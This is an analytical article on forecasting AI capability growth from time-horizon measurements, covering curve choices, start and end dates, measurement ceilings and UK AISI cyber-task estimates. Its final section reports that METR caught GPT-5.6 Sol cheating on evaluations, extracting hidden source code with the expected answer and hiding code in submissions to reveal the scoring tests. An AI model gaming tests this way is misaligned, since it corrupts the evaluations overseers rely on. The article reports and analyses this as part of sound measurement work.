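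The AI slope soon came close to the human one. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a slope of −0.58, against −0.38 for people, and a crossing point of 440 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 had a slope of −0.40 and a crossing point of 444 billion minutes. The post warns against taking that number literally, because dividing by a gap of 0.02 magnifies small errors. If people could do 16-hour tasks 50% of the time, instead of the 22% that METR's data imply, the crossing point for Claude Opus 4.5 would be 36 minutes. The explosive growth therefore depends on a human success curve that METR considers unreliable.

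The post also compared exponential and hyperbolic curves using Akaike weights, which divide a total of 1 between the curves according to fit, with a penalty for extra parameters. For METR's 50% horizon, the exponential got 0.55 and the hyperbola 0.45, practically a tie. For the human-relative measure, the hyperbola got 0.99. Both comparisons leave out GPT-2 and GPT-3, and according to the post, the weights are sensitive to which models are included.

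### The case for a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, reach the opposite conclusion from the same kind of data. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 AI models, the newest being GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from 19 November 2025. The curve's inflection point is 6 June 2025, so on this curve growth was already slowing when they published in February 2026.

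They back up the fit with an argument about causes:

1. An AI model's horizon is the product of two things, the capability of the base model and the gain from training it to reason.
2. Each follows its own S-curve, with rapid early growth and then a plateau.
3. Base capability levelled off because adding data and size became too expensive. Reasoning then took over from September 2024.
4. A product of staggered S-curves looks exponential until the last one flattens.
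5. Growth will therefore stop unless a new breakthrough starts another S-curve.

Ge and colleagues prove the fourth step as a theorem for evenly spaced S-curves of equal steepness. The conclusion depends mostly on the second step, because anything built from a fixed number of S-curves must eventually flatten. They acknowledge that the first step also needs much more testing. The conclusion also depends on breakthroughs running out, and we can't tell from the horizons whether they will. Ge and colleagues describe their account as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, not a forecast or a refutation.

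The theorem also implies a slowdown that METR's data don't show. With two S-curves, the growth rate on the log scale falls to about half after the first inflection and to zero after the second. METR's doubling times instead became shorter after reasoning models arrived. The version Ge and colleagues fit to the data avoids this problem by applying the reasoning factor only to reasoning models, so growth can speed up when they appear.

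The evidence for the logistic curve is weaker than its close fit suggests, because Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes rather than in log minutes, which gives early AI models little influence on the fit. A curve that gave GPT-2 a horizon of five minutes instead of two seconds would be wrong by a factor of 150 but would add only 25 to the sum of squares. A 10% error for GPT-5 would add about 190.

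The logistic curve has a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But METR fitted its exponential to the logs, not to minimize this error. In the five-model example, refitting the exponential in minutes cuts its squared error by about a third. The same paper's score of 2,875 for a product of two exponentials is also misleading, because that curve includes a single exponential as a special case and could not fit worse if both were fitted to minimize squared error. Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison isn't fair.

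Kwa and colleagues considered a logistic curve in 2025 and preferred the exponential. The early part of a logistic curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, so without any sign of levelling off they thought it "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau". This is a reason not to estimate a ceiling, but it doesn't show that there isn't one. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* accepts that no process can grow forever, and gives epidemics as a classic example of growth that levels off. The size of the population limits the number of cases in an epidemic, but forecasters have no comparable limit to help them locate any ceiling on time horizons.

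### The plateau against later measurements

The logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection, so it makes a prediction that can be checked against later AI models. The inflection, on 6 June 2025, falls between the releases of o3, at 94 minutes on the old suite, and GPT-5, at 138. If the curve passes near both, the ceiling is between about three and four and a half hours. The reported mean squared error of 27 over 15 models sets a firmer limit. The squared errors total about 410, so the curve can't miss any one model by more than about 20 minutes. It is therefore below about 158 minutes at GPT-5's release, and the ceiling is below about 5.3 hours.

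Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the newest model in the fit and had a horizon of 4.8 hours on the old suite. That was already above the likely range, but it proves little by itself. METR (2026) warned in January that its error bars had historically been about a factor of two in each direction and were wider for recent models, and that the true figure for Claude Opus 4.5 could be 3.5 hours or 6.5.

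The next models were much further above the curve. METR measured a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which is near the limit of what its tasks can measure. These figures come from the new suite, on which GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer than on the old one. Dividing the 12 hours by 1.55 to correct for this gives 7.7 hours, and halving it to allow for measurement error gives six. Only both adjustments together would bring either model below the 5.3-hour limit.

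The inflection date also fails a more direct test. The horizon should gain fewer minutes per day after an inflection, but it gained about one minute a day between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 and more than five a day between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. A logistic curve could still fit the longer series, but only with a higher ceiling and a later inflection.

The two-part account passes this test. It estimates the inflection point as 21 November 2024 for base capability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning, which is after both new models. From that later date, the reasoning factor can at most double, and the base factor should less than double because it had already reached half its ceiling in 2024. Horizons should therefore grow less than fourfold in total after June 2026. If they instead kept doubling every 4.3 months, they would pass that limit in about nine months, so measurements from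 2027 should be able to distinguish the two-part account from steady exponential growth.

### Tying growth to compute

All the curves so far treat the calendar as the cause of progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, replace it with compute, the amount of calculation that developers spend on training and experiments. In their statistical model, the horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, A:

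Y = F(AC)

Better algorithms come from experiments, so the growth rate of A settles at a fixed multiple, λ/β, of the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, then

growth rate of Y = ε(1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

Here ε is the percentage by which the horizon grows when training compute rises by 1% with the algorithms unchanged. Whitfill and colleagues argue that because horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, ε must have been constant too. Halving the growth rate of compute then halves the growth rate of the horizon, so a doubling time of seven months becomes fourteen.

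A chart of horizons against time can't test this. When compute grows at a steady rate, its log rises in a straight line over time, so time and log compute explain the horizons equally well. Whitfill and colleagues therefore compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, where only the compute differed and the algorithms were the same. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within families, or 95% after they adjusted for some models being trained less efficiently than others.

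The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute made the horizon about 2.8 times as long. With an outside estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, the multiplier in the formula is 0.45 × 1.95, or about 0.9. This agrees quite well with OpenAI's history, in which compute and horizons grew at almost the same rate. The evidence is limited because most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks and there were only two families.

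Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute keeps growing at about its past rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under these projections, models would reach a one-month 50% horizon in 2033 instead of 2029, and a one-month 80% horizon seven years later than they otherwise would. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the growth towards them happens after the slowdown. The largest models in the two families also gained slightly less than a straight line predicts. If that reflects diminishing returns, the delay to a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven.

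The biggest assumption is that compute, not research labour, limits algorithmic progress. If human researchers are included, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%. AI systems that do research themselves could make a much bigger difference, because they might improve algorithms quickly without extra compute. The statistical model assumes this can't happen. Kwa and colleagues thought substantial automation of AI research was likely once horizons reached tens of hours, which is not far above what METR measured for Mythos Preview.

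The delays also depend on how long horizons become before compute growth slows. The 2029 date assumes the seven-month doubling time of 2019–2025. At Moss's 4.3 months, the one-month horizon arrives in September 2028, when the projected slowdown has barely begun, so most of the four-year delay disappears. Later milestones would still be delayed. If compute growth then halved, the 10.6 doublings from one month to 125 years would take about 7.6 years instead of 3.8.

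## How early measurements affect the result

The choice of the first AI model in a window can change the estimated doubling time by more than a factor of two. In its January 2026 update, METR calculated doubling times from three starting years, on both its old and new task suites.

| First year in the fit | Old suite, days | New suite, days | Date of a one-month horizon at the new-suite pace |
|---|---|---|---|
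| 2019 | 196 | 196 | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 165 | 131 | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 | February 2027 |

The last column covers the five doublings from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes to one working month, or 167 hours. Starting in 2024 instead of 2019 makes the date for reaching that horizon 17 months earlier. The two suites show different rates of growth since 2023, but a later start gives faster growth on both.

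The same thing happens with hacking tasks. Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, applied METR's method to 291 offensive cybersecurity tasks, and ten professionals helped estimate how long the tasks take people. *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026) quotes Lyptus's doubling times as 9.8 months for frontier models released since 2019 and 5.7 months for those released since 2024. The two newest models, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, were above both trend lines. The only models Lyptus tested from before 2024 were GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. None of these came out in 2023, so starting the trend in 2023 would give the same doubling time as starting it in 2024.

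Lyptus's long-run doubling time depends heavily on GPT-2. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, GPT-2 had a horizon of about 30 seconds and the newest models about three hours. That is 8.5 doublings in seven years, or one every 9.8 months, so these two end points alone give the published figure. METR put GPT-2's horizon on software tasks at 2 seconds. If Lyptus had found the same for hacking, the end points would give a doubling time of 6.7 months.

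An earlier study shows how uncertain such early horizons are. In *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025), Sean Peters, who later founded Lyptus, used estimated human times on five benchmarks and found a doubling time of about five months over the previous five years. The best models then had a horizon of six minutes, so his trend implies a horizon of about a tenth of a second five years earlier. Lyptus's figure for GPT-2, an even older model, is hundreds of times longer. Lyptus's newer study deserves more weight, since Peters acknowledged in *extending cyber task horizons* (2025) that his first evaluations were single-shot and relied on estimates of human time. But neither study measures the early models precisely enough to establish how fast hacking ability has grown over the long run.

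The newest horizons are uncertain too. When Lyptus let GPT-5.3 Codex process ten million tokens (chunks of text) per task instead of two million, its horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. Using the higher figure as the end point shortens the doubling time since GPT-2 to about eight months.

### Why the oldest models pull so hard

A model's leverage grows with the square of the distance between its release date and the average release date. METR's long-run fit on the new suite uses 14 record-setting models, with an average release date in November 2023. GPT-2 came out in February 2019, nearly five years before that average, while Claude Opus 4.5 came out only two years after it.

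Based on their release dates, GPT-2 has a leverage of 0.50, GPT-3 0.30 and GPT-3.5 0.12. These three of the 14 models have 46% of the total leverage. Claude Opus 4.5, the newest, has only 0.15. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in its Frontier AI Trends Report that time-horizon trends are based on few models, and historical trends on even fewer.

The long-run estimate therefore responds slowly to a change of pace. If the horizons of all four record-setting models from 2025 had been twice as long, the estimated doubling time since 2019 would have fallen from 196 days to 184, while the estimate since 2024 would have fallen from 89 days to 73. The short-window estimate is much more sensitive to both real progress and measurement error.

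### How METR measured GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5

Kwa and colleagues at METR first measured nine models from 2023 and 2024 on tasks of about a minute or more, and found a doubling time of around six months. When they used only the 2024 models, it dropped to three months. They decided that no forecast from so little data would be robust, so they wrote 66 much shorter tasks to extend the trend back to 2019, which METR hadn't originally planned to do.

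These tasks, called Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), take people between 1 and 30 seconds. Each is a single step of software work, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password. The team wrote them before seeing how AI models performed, so it could not have picked tasks to produce a straight trend.

The oldest horizons depend almost entirely on SWAA, as these success rates from Kwa and colleagues show. HCAST is the main set of longer tasks, which take people one minute to 30 hours.

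| AI model | Success on SWAA | Success on HCAST |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 40% | not run |
| GPT-3 | 65% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | 98% | 23% |

GPT-3.5 solved nearly every SWAA task and almost no HCAST task, so its horizon lies somewhere between the task lengths in the two sets. But METR has few tasks of those lengths, because SWAA concentrates on 2 to 15 seconds and most HCAST tasks take more than four minutes. The estimate therefore depends on the logistic curve fitted across this gap. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the gap limits their ability to measure horizons in this range.

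GPT-2 can't take in enough text to work with METR's scaffold, the software through which a model uses tools. It therefore could not attempt the longer tasks, and METR gave it a zero on each of them. This is a safe assumption, since the far more capable GPT-3 also scored zero, and removing the zeros hardly changed the results.

GPT-3's zero is harder to interpret. In one transcript, the model got the command format wrong even after a reminder from the scaffold. It may have failed some tasks because it could not operate the tools, even if it could have given part of the answer. That inability did limit what GPT-3 could do unaided, but a scaffold designed for it might have produced a longer horizon.

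Three other features of the early data could bias the slope:

- Some SWAA tasks are multiple-choice, with a 25% chance of guessing correctly. Guessing lengthens the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3, which makes later growth look slower.
- OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so METR tested later versions that OpenAI advertises as equivalent and gave them the original release dates. If the substitutes are better than the originals, this also makes growth look slower.
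- METR's staff timed themselves on SWAA with an app that counted only reading the question and answering. Contractors did the HCAST tasks, and on those of 5 to 15 minutes they often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit. Overhead of this kind lengthens the horizons of later models, which makes growth look faster.

None of these problems could explain the gap between 196 and 131 days. If the horizons of all three early models were twice as long, the long-run doubling time would be about 219 days, and if they were half as long, it would be about 178. For the doubling time to fall to 131 days, the three horizons would have to be about 30 times shorter, which would put GPT-2's below a tenth of a second. Either progress on METR's tasks sped up, or a minute of human time measures something different for short tasks than for long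 ones.

### The stitched trend

METR calls its long-run trend on the new suite "stitched" because it combines the old suite's horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new horizons for later models. The trend's doubling time is 196 days, the same as on the old suite.

This agreement is weak evidence that the long-run pace is robust. The two fits share three points that together have nearly half the leverage, so they would produce similar results even if the newer horizons had changed a lot. The newer horizons did change enough to cut the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. METR also notes that the stitched points fit a straight line slightly less well.

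Rerunning the old models might not have changed their results much, because all 73 tasks that METR added came from HCAST, on which GPT-3 scored zero and GPT-3.5 scored 1%. Combining the old and new results is therefore probably harmless for the early horizons. It is more of a problem between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, where the two sets of results meet. METR's revision lowered GPT-4's horizon by 35%, and nobody knows whether GPT-3.5's would have fallen too.

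### Whether to keep the early models

A longer window gives a more precise slope. If the models scatter equally around the line in every period, the standard error of METR's slope is about a third as large with data since 2019 as with data since 2023, and a fifth as large as with data since 2024. An analyst who always uses all the data also can't choose the start date that gives the most exciting or most reassuring result.

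In 2025, Kwa and colleagues found some evidence that a single slope was enough to describe the full series. They fitted a trend to models from 2023 onwards, excluding the SWAA tasks, and extended it back to 2019. The doubling time was 172 days on the recent data and 207 days on the full series, a difference within the margin of error.

That evidence has since weakened. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 is now 107 to 161 days, which excludes the long-run figure. Kwa and colleagues had already found that o3 was further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). The Epoch Capabilities Index began rising 1.95 times as fast at about the same time, and Ho and colleagues point out that this is close to the 1.75 times implied by the fall in METR's doubling time from seven months to four. If the slope changed, the long window's small standard error is misleading,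 because it applies to an average pace that may not match the pace in any particular period.

Developers trained GPT-2 and GPT-3 to continue text, not to carry out long tasks with tools. Kwa and colleagues plausibly suggest that growth since 2024 may be faster because developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to take many actions in sequence. If so, we can learn little from the early models about how quickly the current method improves.

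But training methods could change again. Kwa and colleagues warn that this kind of training could be a one-time boost, in which case growth will slow once developers have made the easy gains. The long-run average includes both slow and fast periods, so it may predict the next decade better than the pace of the last two years does. The case for dropping models from before 2023 is stronger for a forecast of a year or two, because those models can't show whether the present pace will last and including them makes a recent change hard to see.

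Forecasters can easily apply the long-run doubling time to a period it doesn't fit. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses METR's seven-month doubling time from GPT-4 onwards and draws the trend line through one hour at Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That rate almost exactly matches the growth between those two models on METR's old suite. But by the release of Claude Opus 4.5, the line reaches only 146 minutes, less than half of what METR measured on the new suite.

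### Starting the window at a bend

Analysts usually drop the early data after noticing that the recent points climb faster. This overstates the evidence for an acceleration, because a measurement error that makes recent growth look faster can both prompt analysts to drop the early data and steepen the trend they fit to the remaining points.

Suppose the frontier grows steadily by half a doubling with each release, but one model's measured horizon is 0.7 doublings too low. The chart seems to bend at that model, so the analyst fits one line to the five models ending with it and another to the five starting with it. The low point lowers the end of the first line, which rises by 0.36 doublings per release, and the start of the second, which rises by 0.64. The pace appears to have become 1.8 times as fast, even though it never changed. An analyst who chose the split in advance would rarely have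 placed it at the largest error.

A test for a breakpoint has to allow for all the dates the analyst could have chosen. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI models' judgement about experiments with that of human experts, does this for its own doubling times. It tries a break at every release date that leaves at least three models on each side and keeps the one with the strongest evidence. It then resamples the data 1,000 times and chooses the break again each time, so the interval for the later doubling time includes uncertainty about when the change happened. Keeping the break at its original date would usually make the interval too narrow.

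In their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues suggested that the trend may have been faster from 2024, but noted that this might be noise and called for a formal test. Models released since the paper provide the cleanest check because they could not have influenced the choice of start date. The table extends both growth rates from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 60 minutes.

| AI model | Days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Forecast at seven months, minutes | Forecast at four months, minutes | Measured, minutes |
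|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 164 | 102 | 152 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 273 | 146 | 283 | 320 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 346 | 185 | 428 | about 720 |

The four-month forecast is closer for all three models. Both forecasts start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was somewhat below the trend, so they start too low. If they start from o3 instead, Claude Opus 4.5 falls about midway between them, but the other two models are still closer to the four-month forecast. Three models are not many, and two come from the same developer, but they are better evidence for a faster recent pace than the data points that first suggested it.

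### Reporting every start date

A simple safeguard is to calculate the doubling time from every possible start date, plot the results and report the range. The table gives these doubling times for the five-model example plus two more record-setting models from METR's new suite, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 (3.6 minutes) and GPT-4o (about 5 minutes).

| First model in the fit | Release date | Models in the fit | Doubling time, days |
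|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 7 | 131 |
| GPT-4, November version | November 2023 | 6 | 104 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 | 90 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 4 | 120 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 3 | 158 |

These fits use only seven models but come within two days of METR's own figures for the periods since 2023 and since 2024. Starting in 2024 gives nearly the shortest doubling time of any available starting point, because a window that opens with GPT-4o leaves out the slow year after GPT-4 but includes all of the steep climb that followed. About 2.6 of the six doublings from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5 are below 30 minutes, mostly in the easy stretch that Nguyen and Fithian identified, which may explain some of the fast pace since 2024.

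The 90-day figure also depends on GPT-4o's measured horizon. METR's interval for that horizon runs from 3 to 10 minutes, and a value of 10 minutes would raise the doubling time to 108 days. In the fit that starts with GPT-4, the same change would move the doubling time by only about three days.

The longer doubling times at the bottom of the table rest on three or four models, so they are not good evidence of a slowdown. UK AISI also finds a somewhat slower pace from a later start, estimating a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results since late 2024. That estimate is for 80% horizons, so it isn't directly comparable with the 89 days.

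It is reasonable to plot only estimates based on at least five models. With that cut-off, METR's data support doubling times of roughly 90 to 196 days. The plot should also show how many models each estimate uses. Neighbouring estimates share most of their data, so similar results don't independently confirm each other.

If an analyst needs a single figure, the best option is to fix the start date before looking at the results, or to tie it to an outside event such as the release of the first reasoning model. The analyst still has to choose the event, and GPT-4's release would be just as defensible but would give a longer doubling time. The full range of estimates lets readers see how much that choice matters.

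## How the choice of end date affects the result

An analyst chooses the start of a window once, but the end moves with every new record-setting model. The newest model has high leverage on the fitted trend because it lies at the edge of the window, and its time horizon is usually the least certain in the series.

### The UK AI Security Institute's cyber estimates

In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI models' 80% time horizons on hacking tasks were doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8x a year. In these tasks, models try to find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems. In February 2026, AISI's estimate was 4.7 months, or about 5.9x a year. By the time AISI published both figures in May, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were far above both trend lines. AISI could not tell whether they marked a new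 trend.

The start date may also have changed between the first two estimates. The February fit begins in late 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, but AISI gives no start date for the November fit. AISI has test results from as early as late 2023. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* compares success on apprentice-level cyber tasks at that time (9%) with success two years later (50%). If the November fit began in late 2023, the February fit left out a slow first year that the November fit included. On METR's tasks, moving the start from 2023 to 2024 cuts the doubling time by a factor of 1.5, and AISI's estimate fell by a factor of 1.7.

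A rough calculation suggests that the start date changed. If both fits began in late 2024, the horizon grew by 1.5 doublings in the year to November and by 3.2 in the 15 months to February, so it more than tripled in the last three months. If both began in late 2023, it grew almost sevenfold in those three months. METR's record for software tasks grew 2.2-fold between Claude Opus 4.5 in November and Claude Opus 4.6 in February. New models alone could have produced AISI's change, but the jump would have to be considerably larger than the one METR measured.

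AISI also refitted the February trend with each AI model left out in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This is good evidence that no single model produced the 4.7-month figure. The refits can't show how the next model will perform, and they all use the same tasks. Only six of those tasks take humans eight hours or more, and AISI has few measurements of how long people take on them. If those six happen to suit AI models, nearly every refit overestimates the newest models' time horizons.

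AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. This is low compared with the limit in its cyber ranges (simulated company networks for AI models to attack), where AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and expects that more would help. Newer models benefit most from extra tokens, so the 2.5 million limit shortens their horizons most and makes growth look slower. But without the limit, success rates on the cyber suite are so high that AISI can't calculate horizons.

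Even with the cap, the two newest models were at the suite's limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Doubling every 4.7 months from there would have brought the horizon to about 40 minutes by April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth when AISI removed the cap. The longest task takes 12 hours, so the suite can't measure how long a task would have to be before either model began to fail.

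METR's software tasks show a much smaller change. AISI fitted its own trend to METR's 80% horizons from o1-preview onwards and got a doubling time of 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4.0 months with it.

AISI published further results on 1 December 2026 but did not give a new doubling time. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling progress since April "striking" and saying there is no evidence that it will slow. The test was Zero Energy, a new range with a hardened network that took five months to design and build. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

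A pass or fail on one network can't give a doubling time, because it doesn't show whether the new models only just succeeded or could have handled a network ten times as hard. The median run time fell from 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra, but run time measures how quickly a model works, not the length of task it can complete. A misconfigured router also gave the models an easier start than AISI intended.

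### Adding one record to the example

Claude Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026, 73 days after Claude Opus 4.5, and METR estimates its time horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes. Adding this model to the window that starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet changes the doubling time that each of the four methods estimates.

| Method | Ending with Claude Opus 4.5, days | Ending with Claude Opus 4.6, days |
|---|---|---|
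| Jump-only | 113 | 97 |
| Least squares on the AI models | 120 | 109 |
| Interpolated, daily | 129 | 122 |
| Step function, daily | 129 | 134 |

Three of the methods show faster growth, but the step-function fit shows slower growth. A record set on the last day of the window has almost no weight in that fit, so the main change to the fit is another 72 days at Claude Opus 4.5's level. If no other model had set a record, the step-function doubling time would have fallen to about 116 days over the next ten weeks, then started to rise again.

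Jump-only growth has the opposite problem, since it gives a new record full weight at once. If the window ends on 4 February, the estimate is 2.4 doublings in 345 days, or one every 143 days. Ending it a day later shortens this to one every 97 days.

For least squares, the effect of a new point depends on how far it lies from the old line. If the new model comes out d days after the old average date and lies e doublings above the old line, the slope changes by

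Δb = (n / (n + 1)) × d × e / Sxx

where n is the number of models before the addition and Sxx includes the new model. The line through the four earlier models predicts about 9 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's release date, so the measured horizon is 0.41 doublings above it. With n = 4, d = 224 and Sxx = 84,631, the slope rises from 0.0083 to 0.0092 doublings a day. A model that falls exactly on the old line leaves the slope unchanged, however impressive its horizon.

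Whether progress appears to accelerate with Claude Opus 4.6 therefore also depends on the start date. These doubling times are least-squares estimates from the seven models in the earlier comparison of start dates, with and without Claude Opus 4.6.

| First model in the fit | Ending with Claude Opus 4.5, days | Ending with Claude Opus 4.6, days |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 131 | 125 |
| GPT-4o | 90 | 91 |
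| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 109 |

An analyst who started with GPT-4o would have concluded that the new model was on trend, while one who started with Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have reported growth about 10% faster than previously thought.

The example leaves out one record, GPT-5.2, which came out between the two Claude models. akimakimov, in *AGI Progress Journal*, gives it a horizon of 394 minutes. Including it changes the least-squares estimate from 109 days to 111 and doesn't affect the jump-only estimate.

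The horizons also aren't fully comparable, because METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the March correction and the others predate it. Aigazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 sets new AI task time horizon record* reports METR's original estimate of about 14.5 hours. With that figure, all five horizons are uncorrected, and the doubling time is 103 days by least squares and 90 by jump-only. Correcting the other four instead would probably change the least-squares figure of 109 days only slightly. It would be 114 days if Claude Opus 4.5's horizon fell by the full 20% and the others stayed the same.

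### Why the newest measurements are the least certain

A time horizon is easiest to estimate when the suite has many tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon. METR's suite has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and too few above 12 hours to show clearly where Claude Opus 4.6 starts to fail. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the estimate of the model's horizon therefore depends more on the assumed shape of the success curve.

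In one check, METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better. AI models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and those failures make the fitted logistic curve shallower. Removing them allowed the curve to drop more steeply, which shortened the horizon.

Another check used only the roughly 85% of tasks that METR keeps private. Most models' horizons changed by 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from excluding RE-Bench, a set of five public machine-learning research tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had success rates of 0% and 25% on two of them, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on both. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate. Still, using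 only private tasks would also have been reasonable, and a few tasks were enough to change the result considerably.

| Horizon used for Claude Opus 4.6 | Hours | Least squares, days | Jump-only, days |
|---|---|---|---|
| First published | 14.5 | 103 | 90 |
| Corrected | 12.0 | 109 | 97 |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | 9 | 121 | 109 |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 | 131 | 122 |

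Without Claude Opus 4.6, the least-squares doubling time was 120 days. Adding the model therefore shortens the doubling time, barely changes it or lengthens it, depending on the measurement used.

All these values are inside METR's original 95% interval, which Aigazine gives as 6 to 98 hours. As the estimate rises across that range, the least-squares doubling time falls from 142 days to 64. The interval extends much further upwards than downwards because the suite has many tasks that could reveal an overestimate but few that could reveal an underestimate.

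Horizon estimates become more certain once METR adds harder tasks. On the old suite, the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times its estimated horizon. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the new suite cut that to 2.3 times. But by then, newer models had begun to approach the new suite's limit. One reply to the post *You're gonna need a bigger boat* says METR cannot accurately measure Claude Opus 4.6's real horizon. Errors from the choice of tasks matter less when models are compared with each other, but this helps little near the suite's limit, because the lack of longer tasks affects only the strongest models.

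### Lower bounds near the ceiling

METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for the early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. An analyst who records this as exactly 16 hours ignores that any higher value would also be consistent with the lower bound. The new model would then seem to confirm the trend almost perfectly, because the line through the five models from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6 predicts 15.7 hours for 7 April 2026, the date of Anthropic's announcement.

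| Assumed horizon for Mythos Preview, hours | Least squares, days | Jump-only, days |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 109 | 102 |
| 32 | 93 | 81 |
| 55 | 84 | 70 |

Jump-only growth appears to slow when the horizon is entered as 16 hours, with its doubling time rising from 97 to 102 days. If 16 hours is a sound lower bound on the horizon, these two figures are upper limits on the doubling time.

Leaving Mythos Preview out would avoid the false precision, but it would also discard the information that the model did very well. Censored regression, a standard method for data with a ceiling, uses that information. An exact measurement enters the fit in the usual way. For a lower bound c on the log₂ horizon, the fit instead uses the probability that the true value is above c:

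P = 1 − Φ((c − a − bx) / σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the typical scatter around the line. This favors lines that pass above the bound, but once a line is well above it, P is close to 1 and going higher makes little difference. With σ set at 0.3 doublings, censored regression gives a doubling time of about 104 days for the six models. That is only 5% shorter than if 16 hours is treated as exact, because there is just one bound and it lies close to the line.

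The error grows as more models reach the ceiling. Suppose eight models come out at equal intervals, each with a horizon half a doubling longer than the last, but the suite can't measure beyond the sixth model's horizon. If the analyst enters the sixth model's horizon for the seventh and eighth as well, the fitted doubling time is 29% too long. A true doubling time of 120 days would come out as 155 days, and the chart would seem to show a plateau. Keeping only record-setting models avoids the false plateau, because ties don't set records, but it ends the series at the sixth model.

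METR's November 2026 update was partly a response to this problem. In the full title of the post, Kinniment and colleagues describe the capabilities it covers as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially on the extended suite. If the longer tasks provide estimates where there were only lower bounds, analysts should replace the earlier values before fitting a new trend.

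### How the treatment of cheating changes a horizon

Some disputes about the newest models involve cheating, and adding more long tasks would not settle them. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to score it.

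The horizon depends mostly on how METR scores these attempts. The last column adds this horizon to the data for the five models from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, using the date of METR's post as the release date.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon, hours | 95% interval, hours | Least squares, days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 | 5–40 | 109, since the model sets no record |
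| Left out of the data | 71 | 13–11,400 | 87 |
| Success | over 270 | not given | 69 or less |

The first and last horizons differ by about 4.6 doublings, or around 16 months of progress at one doubling every 109 days. The scoring rule also determines whether GPT-5.6 Sol belongs in a fit to record-setting models, because a horizon of 11.3 hours would put it slightly below Claude Opus 4.6.

Each of the three rules has a flaw. Counting cheating as failure makes the horizon too short if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

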